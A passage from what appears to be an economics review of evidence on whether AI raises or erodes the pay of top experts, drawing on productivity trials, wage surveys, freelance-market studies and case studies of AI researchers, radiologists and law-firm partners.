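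Ide and Talamàs drew on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), which compared people who had stronger models with people who had weaker ones. Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform. They needed at least a year's experience and a salary above $40,000, and about 90 percent of applicants failed the screening. Each person worked either without AI or with one of 13 models on tasks from their own profession, such as revising a report on a company's expansion or evaluating a vendor's contract.

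Experienced professionals graded the results on a seven-point scale. Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 and increased basic earnings per minute by 81 percent, because people finished sooner. The gains were much larger for analysis and writing than for tasks that required several tools. However, participants had only a simple chatbot, which probably made the multi-tool tasks harder.

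Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent, or two minutes of a 25-minute task. But it did not improve the quality of what people submitted, even though the larger models produced better work without human help. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough.

Money doesn't fully explain this, because a grade of 5 or more doubled the payment and the average grade with AI was below 4, so most participants had a reason to aim higher. Some may have been unable to tell a good answer from a better one. If so, people with better judgement would gain more from each new model, and top experts might gain the most. But when a model gets better at working alone and the person using it adds nothing, an employer also has more reason to leave that person out.

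### The argument that stars gain most

In *Star Advantage* (2025), Matthew Call, Kaifeng Jiang and Connor Idso propose an AI-specific Matthew effect, in which employees who already perform best gain the most from AI. In their view, these employees ask AI better questions and notice its mistakes sooner, and their employers give them more freedom to experiment and more valuable problems to work on. Managers may also credit a star's judgement for work done with AI, but credit the software when someone else submits similar work.

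Call, Jiang and Idso base their argument on earlier research about star employees but present no data on whether stars gain more from AI. The Kenyan trial supports their view that judgement matters in open-ended work. In standardised work, they expect AI to help weaker workers more, and the Alibaba trial shows that the best workers can lose.

More usefully, they distinguish creating value from being paid for it. A lawyer who develops a private way of working with AI can take it to another firm or ask for higher pay to stay. If the firm's system records the lawyer's methods and shares them with colleagues, the firm keeps much of the benefit and the lawyer becomes easier to replace. The customer-support company did something like this when it trained its assistant on the best agents' conversations.

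For a few months, there seemed to be strong evidence that AI favours top scientists. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He claimed to have data on more than a thousand scientists at a large American company that had supposedly given teams access, in random order, to an AI tool for designing new materials. According to the paper, the output of the top scientists nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little. He attributed this to the best scientists' ability to tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

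The paper attracted wide press coverage and praise from leading economists, including Autor and Daron Acemoglu. The two later raised concerns about it with MIT. In May 2025, after an internal review, the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT by then. The paper's results are therefore not usable evidence, and neither is its appealing explanation of why the best scientists gained. Articles from the winter of 2024–25 that say AI doubles the output of top scientists may rest on this paper.

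### Too few top experts

Even a large trial includes hardly any top experts. The best 1 percent of the 758 consultants in Dell'Acqua's trial would be about eight people. If four of them had AI and four did not, AI would have to change their scores by roughly 1.4 standard deviations for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The effects in the patent trial were about a quarter of that size.

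Comparing the stronger half of a group with the weaker half also reveals little about rents at the top, which depend on the gap between the best person and the next best. Suppose the best person in a field scores 100, the second-best 90 and the average person 50. If AI raises the average to 70 but doesn't help the top two, a trial will show a much smaller gap between the halves, yet the best person's lead will still be 10. If AI instead raises only the second-best person to 98, the lead will shrink to 2, but a trial with hundreds of participants will show almost no effect.

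One trial, run by METR in early 2025, did recruit people who knew their work very well. Its 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer on those tasks, although they believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. They used the models available at the time, so the result does not show what current ones can do.

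METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and found signs of a speed-up, but it considered the data unreliable because many developers had declined to take part or held back certain tasks to avoid working without AI. Researchers may therefore find it hardest to form a control group where people expect AI to help most.

In all these trials, strong and weak workers did the same tasks with AI assistance, and AI did not take over the experts' easier cases. The Swedish MASAI trial came closer to doing this, since AI reduced the number of mammogram readings. But it measured workload and cancers found, and did not compare how the best radiologists and their colleagues used the time saved. As Ide and Talamàs showed, a narrower performance gap does not necessarily mean that an expert's hour is worth less.

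Trials also hold prices fixed. Merali paid $15 for a task that met the minimum standard, however long it took, so people who worked faster earned more per minute. In a market where everyone had the same AI, clients could bargain the fee down. If it fell in proportion to the time saved, to about $8.30, consultants would earn no more per minute than before, and their clients would get the whole benefit of the faster work.

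## How have the pay premia for schooling, experience and skill changed since 2022?

Pay data include the price changes that trials leave out, but they mostly measure skill premia rather than rents. The degree premium, for example, compares the pay of all graduates with that of all non-graduates.

In the United States, the degree premium stopped growing well before ChatGPT. Katz's *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (2025) finds that it rose from 1980 until about 2015 and has been flat since, and that overall wage inequality has narrowed modestly over the last decade. Rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only a third of the growth between 2000 and 2023.

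Katz treats pay differences as the outcome of a race between technology, which raises demand for educated workers, and schooling, which raises their supply. The standard model of that race predicts a higher schooling premium in the 2020s than workers actually received. Something was already holding the premium down, so a flat or falling premium since 2022 is, by itself, weak evidence about AI's effect. To isolate that effect, researchers need to compare occupations that AI affects a lot with those it hardly affects.

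### A year of schooling pays slightly less

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, used data for 2018 to June 2026 from the Current Population Survey, a US government survey of households. They ranked occupations by how much the abilities each one requires overlap with what AI can do, using an index from 2021, before ChatGPT. They then compared the top quarter, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the bottom quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

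Each extra year of schooling added 7.5 log points to pay in the exposed occupations before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 6.9 afterwards. (For small changes, a log point is about 1 percent.) In the unexposed occupations it added 1.7 in both periods. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.55 log points, about 7 percent of the earlier return. For someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague in the same exposed occupation, this cuts the pay advantage from about 35 percent to about 32 percent.

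Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain the fall with a model in which schools teach codified knowledge, the kind that people can write down, and AI supplies more of the same. In one version, the return to a year of schooling is

λθh,

where λ is the proportion by which a year of schooling increases a worker's codified knowledge, θ is the weight of codified knowledge in output, and h is the fraction of that knowledge that comes from the worker and not from AI. Suppose θ is constant and AI supplied nothing before ChatGPT. A 7 percent fall in the return then means that h has dropped from 1 to about 0.93, so AI has added only about 8 percent to what the worker knows. Educated workers may produce as much as ever in this model, or more, but their knowledge is less scarce.

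Some of the checks support this finding. The fall does not appear when the shock is instead dated to the pandemic, in January 2020. It is only a little smaller without computer and mathematical occupations, where layoffs at technology firms might have distorted pay.

Other checks raise doubts. The estimate for the first year after ChatGPT's release is 0.91 log points, well above the average for the whole period, although firms were only beginning to adopt the technology. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also compared two groups of occupations with low exposure to AI and found a fall of similar size. They discount this result because the gap between those groups was already narrowing before the release, but it still suggests that returns to schooling can shift between occupations for reasons unrelated to AI.

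### Experience pays more early in a career and less later

The same study found that the return to experience, measured in years since leaving school, rose early in careers and fell late in them. For someone with three years' experience in an exposed occupation, another year now adds 0.26 log points more to pay than it otherwise would have. The increase disappears at about 18 years' experience, and at 25 years, another year adds 0.12 log points less than it otherwise would have.

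These figures describe the value of one more year, so pay does not start to fall at 18 years. Adding up the yearly changes gives the effect on pay. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that a person in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience earns 3.2 log points less than if pay had followed the same path as in unexposed occupations. Starting from that figure, their fitted curve implies roughly the following.

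| Years of experience | Change in the value of one more year (log points) | Change in pay with 16 years of schooling (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 | −5.1 |
| 15 | +0.05 | −3.2 |
| 18 | 0 | −3.1 |
| 25 | −0.12 | −3.5 |
| 35 | −0.29 | −5.6 |

People in mid-career lost the least. The pay of someone with 35 years' experience has barely fallen relative to a near-beginner's, but it has fallen by about 2.5 log points relative to that of a colleague with 18 years. This counts against the idea that AI raises veterans' rents, because the colleague with 18 years' experience is much more likely than the near-beginner to be the next-best solver. If AI had taken the beginners' work and left valuable work for the most experienced people, we would expect each extra year of experience to be worth more throughout a career.

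Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that judgement acquired through practice becomes more valuable when codified knowledge is easy to obtain, and that people learn most from practice in their first years. They also suggest that experience loses value where it consists of familiarity with older tools and routines. For example, a caseworker's sense of which clients need closer attention may become more valuable even as their knowledge of the old way of filing cases becomes less useful.

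Neither of two earlier models predicts the whole pattern. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that the advice-only AI in Ide and Talamàs's model would flatten pay across the entire career, because it helps the least knowledgeable most. In Ide's model of novices and experts, automating entry-level work raises experts' income relative to novices'. That fits the early rise, but the model has only two career stages and can't produce a later reversal.

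The late-career fall is the less certain part of the result. Returns at 25 years of experience may already have been drifting before ChatGPT (a test for this gives p = 0.06), and more flexible curves place the decline later, with clear losses only at 30 to 35 years. The early-career rise is much smaller when Levy Yeyati and colleagues use another index of exposure, based on how much time a language model could save on each task. The schooling result changes less under that index, to a fall of 0.42 log points.

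These estimates don't rule out larger rents for a few people. Like occupational averages, they don't separate the best surgeons from mediocre ones of the same age.

### On Upwork, signs of skill win fewer contracts

Freelance markets may react to AI sooner than employers do, because clients choose someone new for each task and can compare many candidates. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) covers 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

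Siddiq and Zhang used freelancers' self-descriptions, credentials, reputations on the site and hourly rates to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win in a quarter. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the three skill signals (self-description, credentials and reputation) fell by about 7.8 percent in the most exposed work, such as translation, relative to unexposed work. The contribution of the hourly rate rose by 1.1 percent. Over the last four quarters the changes were larger, with a fall of 10.1 percent and a rise of 1.8 percent.

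Part of the fall is arithmetic, because the four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and the most exposed freelancers won 7 percent fewer contracts. But this doesn't explain why the contribution of price grew while the other three shrank, or why credentials lost almost as much as self-descriptions. Clients might stop trusting a self-description because AI could have written it, but that reason doesn't apply to a credential such as a degree.

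Siddiq and Zhang found more direct evidence by comparing freelancers with strong skill signals to those with weak ones. In the work most exposed to AI, demand for the stronger half fell by about 6 percent relative to the weaker half, and by about 10 percent in the last four quarters. Demand also shifted from more expensive freelancers to cheaper ones by about 8 percent in the last four quarters, but this shift is not statistically significant over the whole period.

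One would expect this if AI narrows the gap between the best freelancer and the next best, because a better translator who keeps charging the old premium then loses the contract.

The study counts contracts, not income, and it uses profiles and hourly rates as they stood in March 2026, so it leaves out anyone who had closed their account by then. Like the trials, it compares the stronger half with the weaker half, which provides little evidence about top experts.

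*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), an earlier study of the same marketplace, also found that being good at the job did not protect freelancers from losses. It followed about 80,000 freelancers until April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, those who offered writing, editing or proofreading won 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to freelancers in less affected work. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after image generators were released in 2022.

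Hui and colleagues measured freelancers' quality using indicators such as past earnings, client ratings and hourly rates. By most of these measures, better freelancers lost somewhat more than others, although many of the differences are not statistically significant. Better freelancers may have lost more because they kept charging higher prices when a cheap alternative became available, or because weaker freelancers were quicker to use AI themselves.

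Experts can also lose business when they are still better than their competitors, if clients can no longer tell. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) simulates a labour market in which written applications stop revealing ability. Employers then hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Experts in this position would lose pay even though nobody had become better at doing their work, and they could regain it by finding another way to prove their ability.

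Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online marketplace that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Afterwards, employers gave more weight to reputation in deciding whom to interview, but not noticeably more in deciding whom to hire, and they gave no more weight to price. Siddiq and Zhang found instead that reputation counted for less and price for more. The difference matters for top experts, whose reputations gain value if clients trust no other signal, but lose value if clients think an ordinary freelancer with AI is good enough.

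### What job advertisements show in Beijing and elsewhere

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for effects on advertised pay in about 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. It uses five language models to rate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then averages the ratings for each neighbourhood. For each standard deviation of higher exposure in 2018, a neighbourhood's advertised pay fell by about 14 percent relative to others after 2022. This estimate allows for tighter regulation of technology firms, the recovery from Covid and the property slump.

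The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The estimated effect was largest in 2023, at about 17.5 percent. By 2024 it had shrunk to about 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

The results by education are more relevant to top experts. Greater exposure to AI went with lower pay where job advertisements asked for the most education, such as a master's degree or more, and with higher pay where they asked for little. Jobs for highly educated people also became more common in the exposed neighbourhoods even as the pay for those jobs fell, which He and colleagues call a "high-skill trap". They see this as a sign that AI makes the best-educated workers' skills less scarce. But the pattern is a correlation among neighbourhood averages. When they tested whether it emerged with ChatGPT's release,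 the estimate was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.178).

The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, divides jobs exposed to AI into two groups, along the lines of Autor and Thompson's historical estimates. In "professionalised" jobs, AI takes over the less expert tasks. For example, it screens CVs and leaves a recruiter to negotiate contracts. In "democratised" jobs, AI takes over the more expert tasks. In six countries with suitable data, average advertised pay rose 37 percent in professionalised jobs and 26 percent in democratised ones from 2021 to 2025.

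PwC describes this as 42 percent faster growth. Over four years, pay in professionalised jobs rose by about 9 percent relative to pay in democratised jobs. PwC counts 22 percent of advertised jobs as professionalised and 52 percent as democratised, so the less favourable change is more than twice as common.

Both sets of results can be right, because He and colleagues compared places with more and less exposure to AI, while PwC compared two kinds of exposed job. AI could lower pay in exposed work generally, but lower it less where people still do the expert tasks.

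PwC advises companies on AI and uses the barometer to urge them to invest in AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how they respond. Some of its figures also need careful reading, such as its finding that jobs that call for AI skills pay 62 percent more than other jobs in the same sector. This comparison does not adjust for education, experience or location, so part of the difference may exist because these jobs tend to go to well-educated people in expensive cities.

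### When hiring changes look like pay changes

Employers can respond to AI by changing whom they hire as well as what they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19 percent employment gap among exposed workers aged 22 to 25, but no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025, though they see no widespread job loss across the economy. High interest rates might also have discouraged hiring, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that they do not explain well a decline concentrated at entry level.

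Experienced workers have therefore been more likely than young ones to keep their jobs, but this doesn't mean their rents have grown. A firm may keep its senior staff because they are still useful but decline to raise their pay because a mid-career employee with AI could do most of the same work.

Changes in who is employed can distort estimates of the return to experience, just as they can distort an occupation's average pay. This can happen even when each person's pay follows the same path as before. Suppose the weaker half of an occupation's beginners earn $25 an hour and the stronger half earn $35, for an average of $30, and everyone who stays gets a 10 percent raise over three years. If nobody leaves, the average rises to $33, and experience adds 10 percent. If firms dismiss half of the weaker workers, the average among those who remain is almost $35, and experience seems to add 16 percent.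 If firms instead dismiss nobody but hire half as many weaker beginners, average starting pay rises to nearly $32. People hired three years earlier still earn $33 on average, so experience seems to add only 4 percent.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that their early-career result could partly reflect such selection. The share of workers under 30 in the exposed occupations fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the unexposed ones, although that trend began before ChatGPT. As the example shows, selection could lead them to overestimate or underestimate the increase in the return to early experience.

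PwC reports that employers increasingly ask beginners for skills that used to be typical of senior staff, such as leadership and strategic decision-making. In the American occupations most exposed to AI, advertisements for entry-level jobs of this kind grew 35 percent between 2019 and 2025, while those for other entry-level jobs fell 10 percent. Part of this contrast may come from PwC's method, which counts a job as more senior if a new skill appears in its advertisements at least ten times. Occupations with more advertisements reach that number more easily, so growing occupations are more likely to count as more senior even if the work hasn't changed.

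Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard find that AI chatbots have had almost no effect on average pay in Denmark. They linked workers' answers about using chatbots to official records of their earnings and hours. Many workers used chatbots and their tasks changed, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that the estimates rule out average effects on earnings larger than 1 percent over the period studied.

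Levy Yeyati and colleagues consider their results compatible with this, because gains for some workers could offset losses for others. That does not fully reconcile the findings, since they estimate a loss of about 3 percent for a typical mid-career graduate in an exposed occupation. A better explanation may be that the studies measure different things. The Danish study measures the effect of adopting AI by comparing users with non-users. If AI makes an occupation's knowledge less scarce, pay can fall for everyone in it, including those who never use a chatbot, and that comparison would miss the fall.

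### The pay that surveys hide

The American survey can't show what has happened to the highest earners, because its published data don't include their actual pay. Until March 2023, the data listed anyone who earned more than $2,884.61 a week, or about $150,000 a year, as earning that amount. The Census Bureau then began replacing that figure with the average for the top 3 percent of earners. Under either rule, a lawyer who earns $400,000 looks the same as one who earns $4 million. These limits hide the pay of 11.5 percent of workers in the exposed occupations, compared with 0.7 percent in the unexposed ones.

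The new rule also raised top earners' recorded pay in 2023 without any change in their actual pay. Since top earners are mostly well educated and in occupations exposed to AI, this could make schooling seem to pay better after ChatGPT's release. It may help explain why a 2026 working paper by Absawy, which uses the same survey, reports a rising education premium.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the fact that these people earned more than the limit, and they estimate how much more by assuming that the logarithms of wages follow a bell curve. When they instead treated the recorded pay as actual pay, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 log points to 0.09, because everyone above the limit in a given month was then counted as earning the same, whatever their schooling. When they applied the old limit to every year, the fall was 0.53. The experience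 result hardly changed in either case.

The estimate for schooling depends on an assumption about the people whose pay matters most for expert rents. If the best lawyer's pay doubled from $1 million to $2 million, the published record for that lawyer would show only the small change in the average for all top earners. The records for star AI researchers also show this average instead of their actual pay.

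## What is happening to pay at the very top?

Official surveys don't show what the highest earners make, so the evidence comes mostly from company accounts, recruiters, billing data and the press. Some top earners are now paid as much as sports stars. Economists have a standard explanation for why a small lead in ability can be worth so much.

### How a small lead becomes a large income

In 1981 Sherwin Rosen described how small differences in ability can produce very large differences in pay. Garicano's *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025) summarises the two conditions this requires. One person's work must be able to reach a mass market at little extra cost, and quantity must not be able to replace quality. Recorded music meets both, because everyone can play the same song and a Taylor Swift fan won't accept two lesser singers instead. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers*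 (2026) estimates that Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other very popular singers earned $5–25 million. Pay varies much less among people who serve one client at a time. An American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

Suppose students would pay up to $110 for one lecturer's course and $100 for another's. If each teaches a class of 30, the better lecturer can charge $10 more per student and earns an extra $300. Now suppose both record their courses and can sell them to a million students at no extra cost. The weaker lecturer would cut the price almost to zero to avoid losing every student, and the better one could then sell to everyone at about $10. The better lecturer would earn about $10 million and the other almost nothing, even though students value the courses the same as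 before. The better lecturer's rent is the $10 gap multiplied by the number of students.

In Rosen's model, someone of ability *q* charges *p*(*q*) per customer and serves *m*(*q*) customers, so a small gain in ability adds *p*′(*q*)*m*(*q*) to income. Better performers serve more customers, so the same gain in ability is worth more to them.

Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that this model does not strictly need the second condition, poor substitution. Total earnings can grow faster than talent simply because more talented people produce more. Poor substitution matters for whether pay per unit of work also grows faster than talent. So a large income at the top does not prove that nobody else could do the work.

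### More reach, but closer substitutes

AI can let one expert direct many agents. Suppose an assistant's yearly work is worth $200,000 if the best expert chooses the method and $198,000 if the next-best expert does. The best expert's choice is then worth an extra $2,000 with one assistant, and an extra $2 million with a thousand AI agents that each do as much as the assistant.

The same AI can also make quantity a better substitute for quality. Where people can recognise a correct answer, many cheap attempts can replace one good one. AI can also become the best alternative to the expert for choosing methods. If it could raise the value of each agent's work to $199,500 without the expert, the expert's advantage would fall from $2 million to $500,000. If AI chose as well as the expert, that advantage would disappear.

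AI researchers, radiologists and elite lawyers show different parts of this process. These are selected cases without comparison groups, so they can't establish how AI has affected pay. Pay in a boom also reflects demand for whatever is booming, which matters most for AI researchers.

### AI researchers

Epoch AI estimates that postdoctoral researchers in AI earn around $50,000 a year, most researchers at the leading companies around $1 million, and the stars over $30 million. These are rough figures, since the first comes from a government report, the second from a salary website and the third from news stories.

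To show how a modest difference in skill could explain such a gap in pay, Epoch AI imagines a company that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they learn the same two things.

If each insight raises yearly revenue by 10 cents per user, the star's third insight is worth $100 million a year to a company with a billion users, but only $100,000 to one with a million. The star is 50 percent better in both cases. A 100-fold difference in pay therefore does not necessarily mean a 100-fold difference in ability. Epoch AI adds that this matters for forecasts of AI progress, since simulating a star researcher might speed up research less than the pay gap suggests.

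The example assumes that very good researchers think alike. If two of them each learned two different things, together they would outdo the star. It also assumes that compute is scarce. If the company could run 15 experiments and the very good researcher still learned from one in five, they would match the star's three insights. The five extra experiments would cost $50 million at $10 million each, so the star would be worth at most $50 million more than the very good researcher. AI that chooses experiments well lowers this limit further, and in *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 already chose them more efficiently than the recruited experts.

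Automating easier work probably did not cause the initial surge in top pay. Reports that Meta was offering researchers up to $100 million date from mid-2025, only months after METR's trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The reports also describe different kinds of payment. Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* calls the $100 million a signing bonus, but Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* quotes Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann as saying it was spread over four years, which is $25 million a year. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson denied anyone had received a signing bonus of that size.

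Epoch AI also discusses other explanations. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Researchers in China call this knowledge a recipe. A recruiter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* said that only about 200 people in the country could lead a large training run. A company that hires one of them can avoid many failed experiments. But the premium for this knowledge should fade as it spreads or becomes outdated, whereas a premium for good judgement could last. Many top researchers also manage teams, so part of their pay may be for management.

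Competition between companies can raise pay further. If a company expects to earn $1 trillion by winning the race to automate human work, a researcher who improves its chances by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $100 million to it. If the researcher comes from a rival whose chances fall by the same amount, the world gains nothing from the move. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, and that the premium goes to whichever job is currently the bottleneck. By one count, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

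Pay has also risen sharply below the top. OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 staff in 2025, who cost an average of about £2.3 million each, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The average was £1.1 million the year before (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星*, relaying a Guardian report). The staff include people in sales and government affairs, although researchers get the largest packages. About two-thirds of the total was company shares, so much of this pay depends on what investors think OpenAI is worth.

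In China, 华尔街见闻 reports that the least an ordinary algorithm researcher would accept is now 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral interns on core projects can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, while two years ago such interns averaged 10,000 yuan a month. That comparison exaggerates the increase because it compares the best-paid interns with an earlier average. Still, when pay doubles for ordinary researchers too, rising demand for AI is a simpler explanation than growing scarcity at the very top. None of these figures shows whether the pay gap between top researchers and their colleagues has widened.

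### Radiologists

American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to a Medscape survey cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their number has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, but the population has aged and more people have health insurance. In May 2026 one recruiting platform counted 7,469 open positions, about a fifth of them open for more than 60 days.

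Software has been able to read images well for years, but American radiologists still handle most of the easier cases themselves. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be liable if AI missed a diagnosis. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz explains that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check which findings are real. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that hospitals short of radiologists are buying AI to handle more scans, not to replace radiologists.

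Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Garicano put it at 30 percent of their time in an interview with Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. The rest includes planning the diagnosis and talking to patients and other doctors. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, a radiologist could do at most about 43 percent more of this other work, and only if enough patients and colleagues needed it.

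High pay in radiology is therefore evidence that a profession can prosper alongside capable AI, but it is hardly a test of whether removing easy cases raises the pay of top experts. The survey figure is an average for the whole specialty, so it doesn't show whether the best-paid radiologists have pulled ahead of the rest.

Removing the easy cases could even lower pay at first. The breast radiologist Wendie Berg has suggested that autonomous AI, combined with a recent move to paying breast radiologists mainly by volume, may lead to "dramatic shifts in compensation", according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026). Radiologists in the German screening study read the mammograms that AI marked normal much faster than the rest. If they received the same fee for every mammogram and AI took over all those it marked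 normal, they would earn about a quarter less per hour of reading. The remaining mammograms would be harder to read, but radiologists would earn more for them only if insurers raised the fee.

### Elite lawyers

At the largest American law firms, partners' hourly rates have risen 29 percent since 2023, according to data from the legal technology company Persuit in Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026). Rates for associates, the junior lawyers who work for them, have risen 33 percent, to an average of $798 an hour. A partner's hour has therefore become about 3 percent cheaper relative to an associate's. If AI had already made junior work abundant and partners' judgement scarcer, one would expect partners' rates to have risen faster than associates'.

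AI has nevertheless begun to take over junior work. In a February 2026 LexisNexis survey, more than half of the lawyers who used AI said they were already doing such work faster. Hourly rates don't show how many hours firms bill, and partners earn much of their profit by charging clients more for associates' time than it costs the firm.

Suppose a partner bills 1,500 hours a year at $1,600 an hour and has five associates, who each bill 1,800 hours at $800 an hour and cost the firm $500,000 a year. AI then halves the associates' hours on each case at negligible cost. The number of cases stays the same, and the firm keeps half the associates' time.

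| | Fees for partner's work | Fees for associates' work | Cost of associates | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $2.4 million | $7.2 million | $2.5 million | $7.1 million |
| With AI, clients pay by the hour | $2.4 million | $3.6 million | $1.25 million | $4.75 million |
| With AI, clients pay the same total as before | $2.4 million | $7.2 million | $1.25 million | $8.35 million |

If clients pay by the hour, the partner's profit falls by a third, and the partner would have to charge almost $3,200 an hour to restore it. If clients keep paying the old total, profit rises by 18 percent. The partner's skill and hours are the same in all three rows. In Ide and Talamàs's model, top experts gain because AI replaces expensive helpers. This partner loses in the second row because the helpers were a source of profit.

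Large clients want the savings from AI. Morgan Stanley and Citigroup have told law firms that they will introduce new payment arrangements, and Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves and expects a share of the savings, according to a Financial Times report cited by Human Resources Director. Eric Grossman, Morgan Stanley's general counsel, called the way top lawyers earn money "extraordinarily unstable". These banks are negotiating prices, so they have reason to exaggerate. Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, did not yet see a general move away from hourly billing, but expected fixed fees for routine work and hourly fees for complex work.

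Under that arrangement, partners could charge more for the hardest cases and still earn less overall. Rates may also have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as inflation or strong demand for legal work. The averages also don't separate the most sought-after partners from the rest.

### When AI no longer needs supervision

Garicano expects the highest earners to gain only for as long as AI needs their supervision. In Silicon Continent, he defines a supervision threshold that separates tasks AI can do with minimal oversight, such as drafting a standard employment contract, from tasks above it that require judgement, such as noticing when an unusual deal needs different wording. People whose skill is above the threshold can direct far more work than before, while people below it compete with AI but can't supervise it.

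As AI improves, the skill needed to supervise it rises. In an interview with Epoch AI, Garicano said that fewer people would then receive superstar gains. Suppose 1,000 experts can catch an AI's mistakes and each directs 10 agents. If a better AI makes subtler mistakes that only 50 of them can catch, those 50 might direct 200 agents each. The experts would still supervise 10,000 agents in total, but 950 of them would have lost their role. If the AI then stops needing supervision, the other 50 lose theirs too. Garicano expects this last change to be sudden, because AI helps people do a job better until it can do the job alone.

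A task that needs a human does not always earn that person a rent. Garicano said that if 99 of 100 tasks were automated and the last one needed a person, people would capture the rent. Mounk replied that this depends on how many people can do the last task. If seven people are needed and hardly anyone else is good enough, those seven could become very rich, but if a thousand are needed and a million are able, the pay will be low.

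It also matters what kind of supervision AI needs. Garicano distinguishes four scenarios.

| | AI has basic knowledge | AI has expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| AI can work alone | Top experts gain and entry-level jobs disappear | Firms keep only a few experts, for problems beyond AI |
| AI can only assist a person | Novices catch up with more experienced workers | Experts lose most of their lead over novices |

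Top experts gain most clearly in the upper-left cell, where AI handles routine cases by itself and refers the exceptions. In the bottom row, AI needs supervision and mainly helps less skilled people. In September 2025 Garicano placed most generative AI in the left-hand column, but it has since moved to the right, at least in mathematics.

Capitalisn't's *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job* reports that *Messy Jobs*, Garicano's book with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, argues that the jobs that survive will be the messiest, not the hardest. A job is messy when its tasks are hard to separate or depend on relationships and authority. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises his view that workers have more to fear from unbundling, in which firms split up a job and give AI the parts it can do. More people can then do what is left, so rents collapse. A partner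 whom clients trust to make difficult decisions might keep a high income after AI can answer the hardest legal questions, but a specialist whom firms consult only for those answers would have much less to sell.
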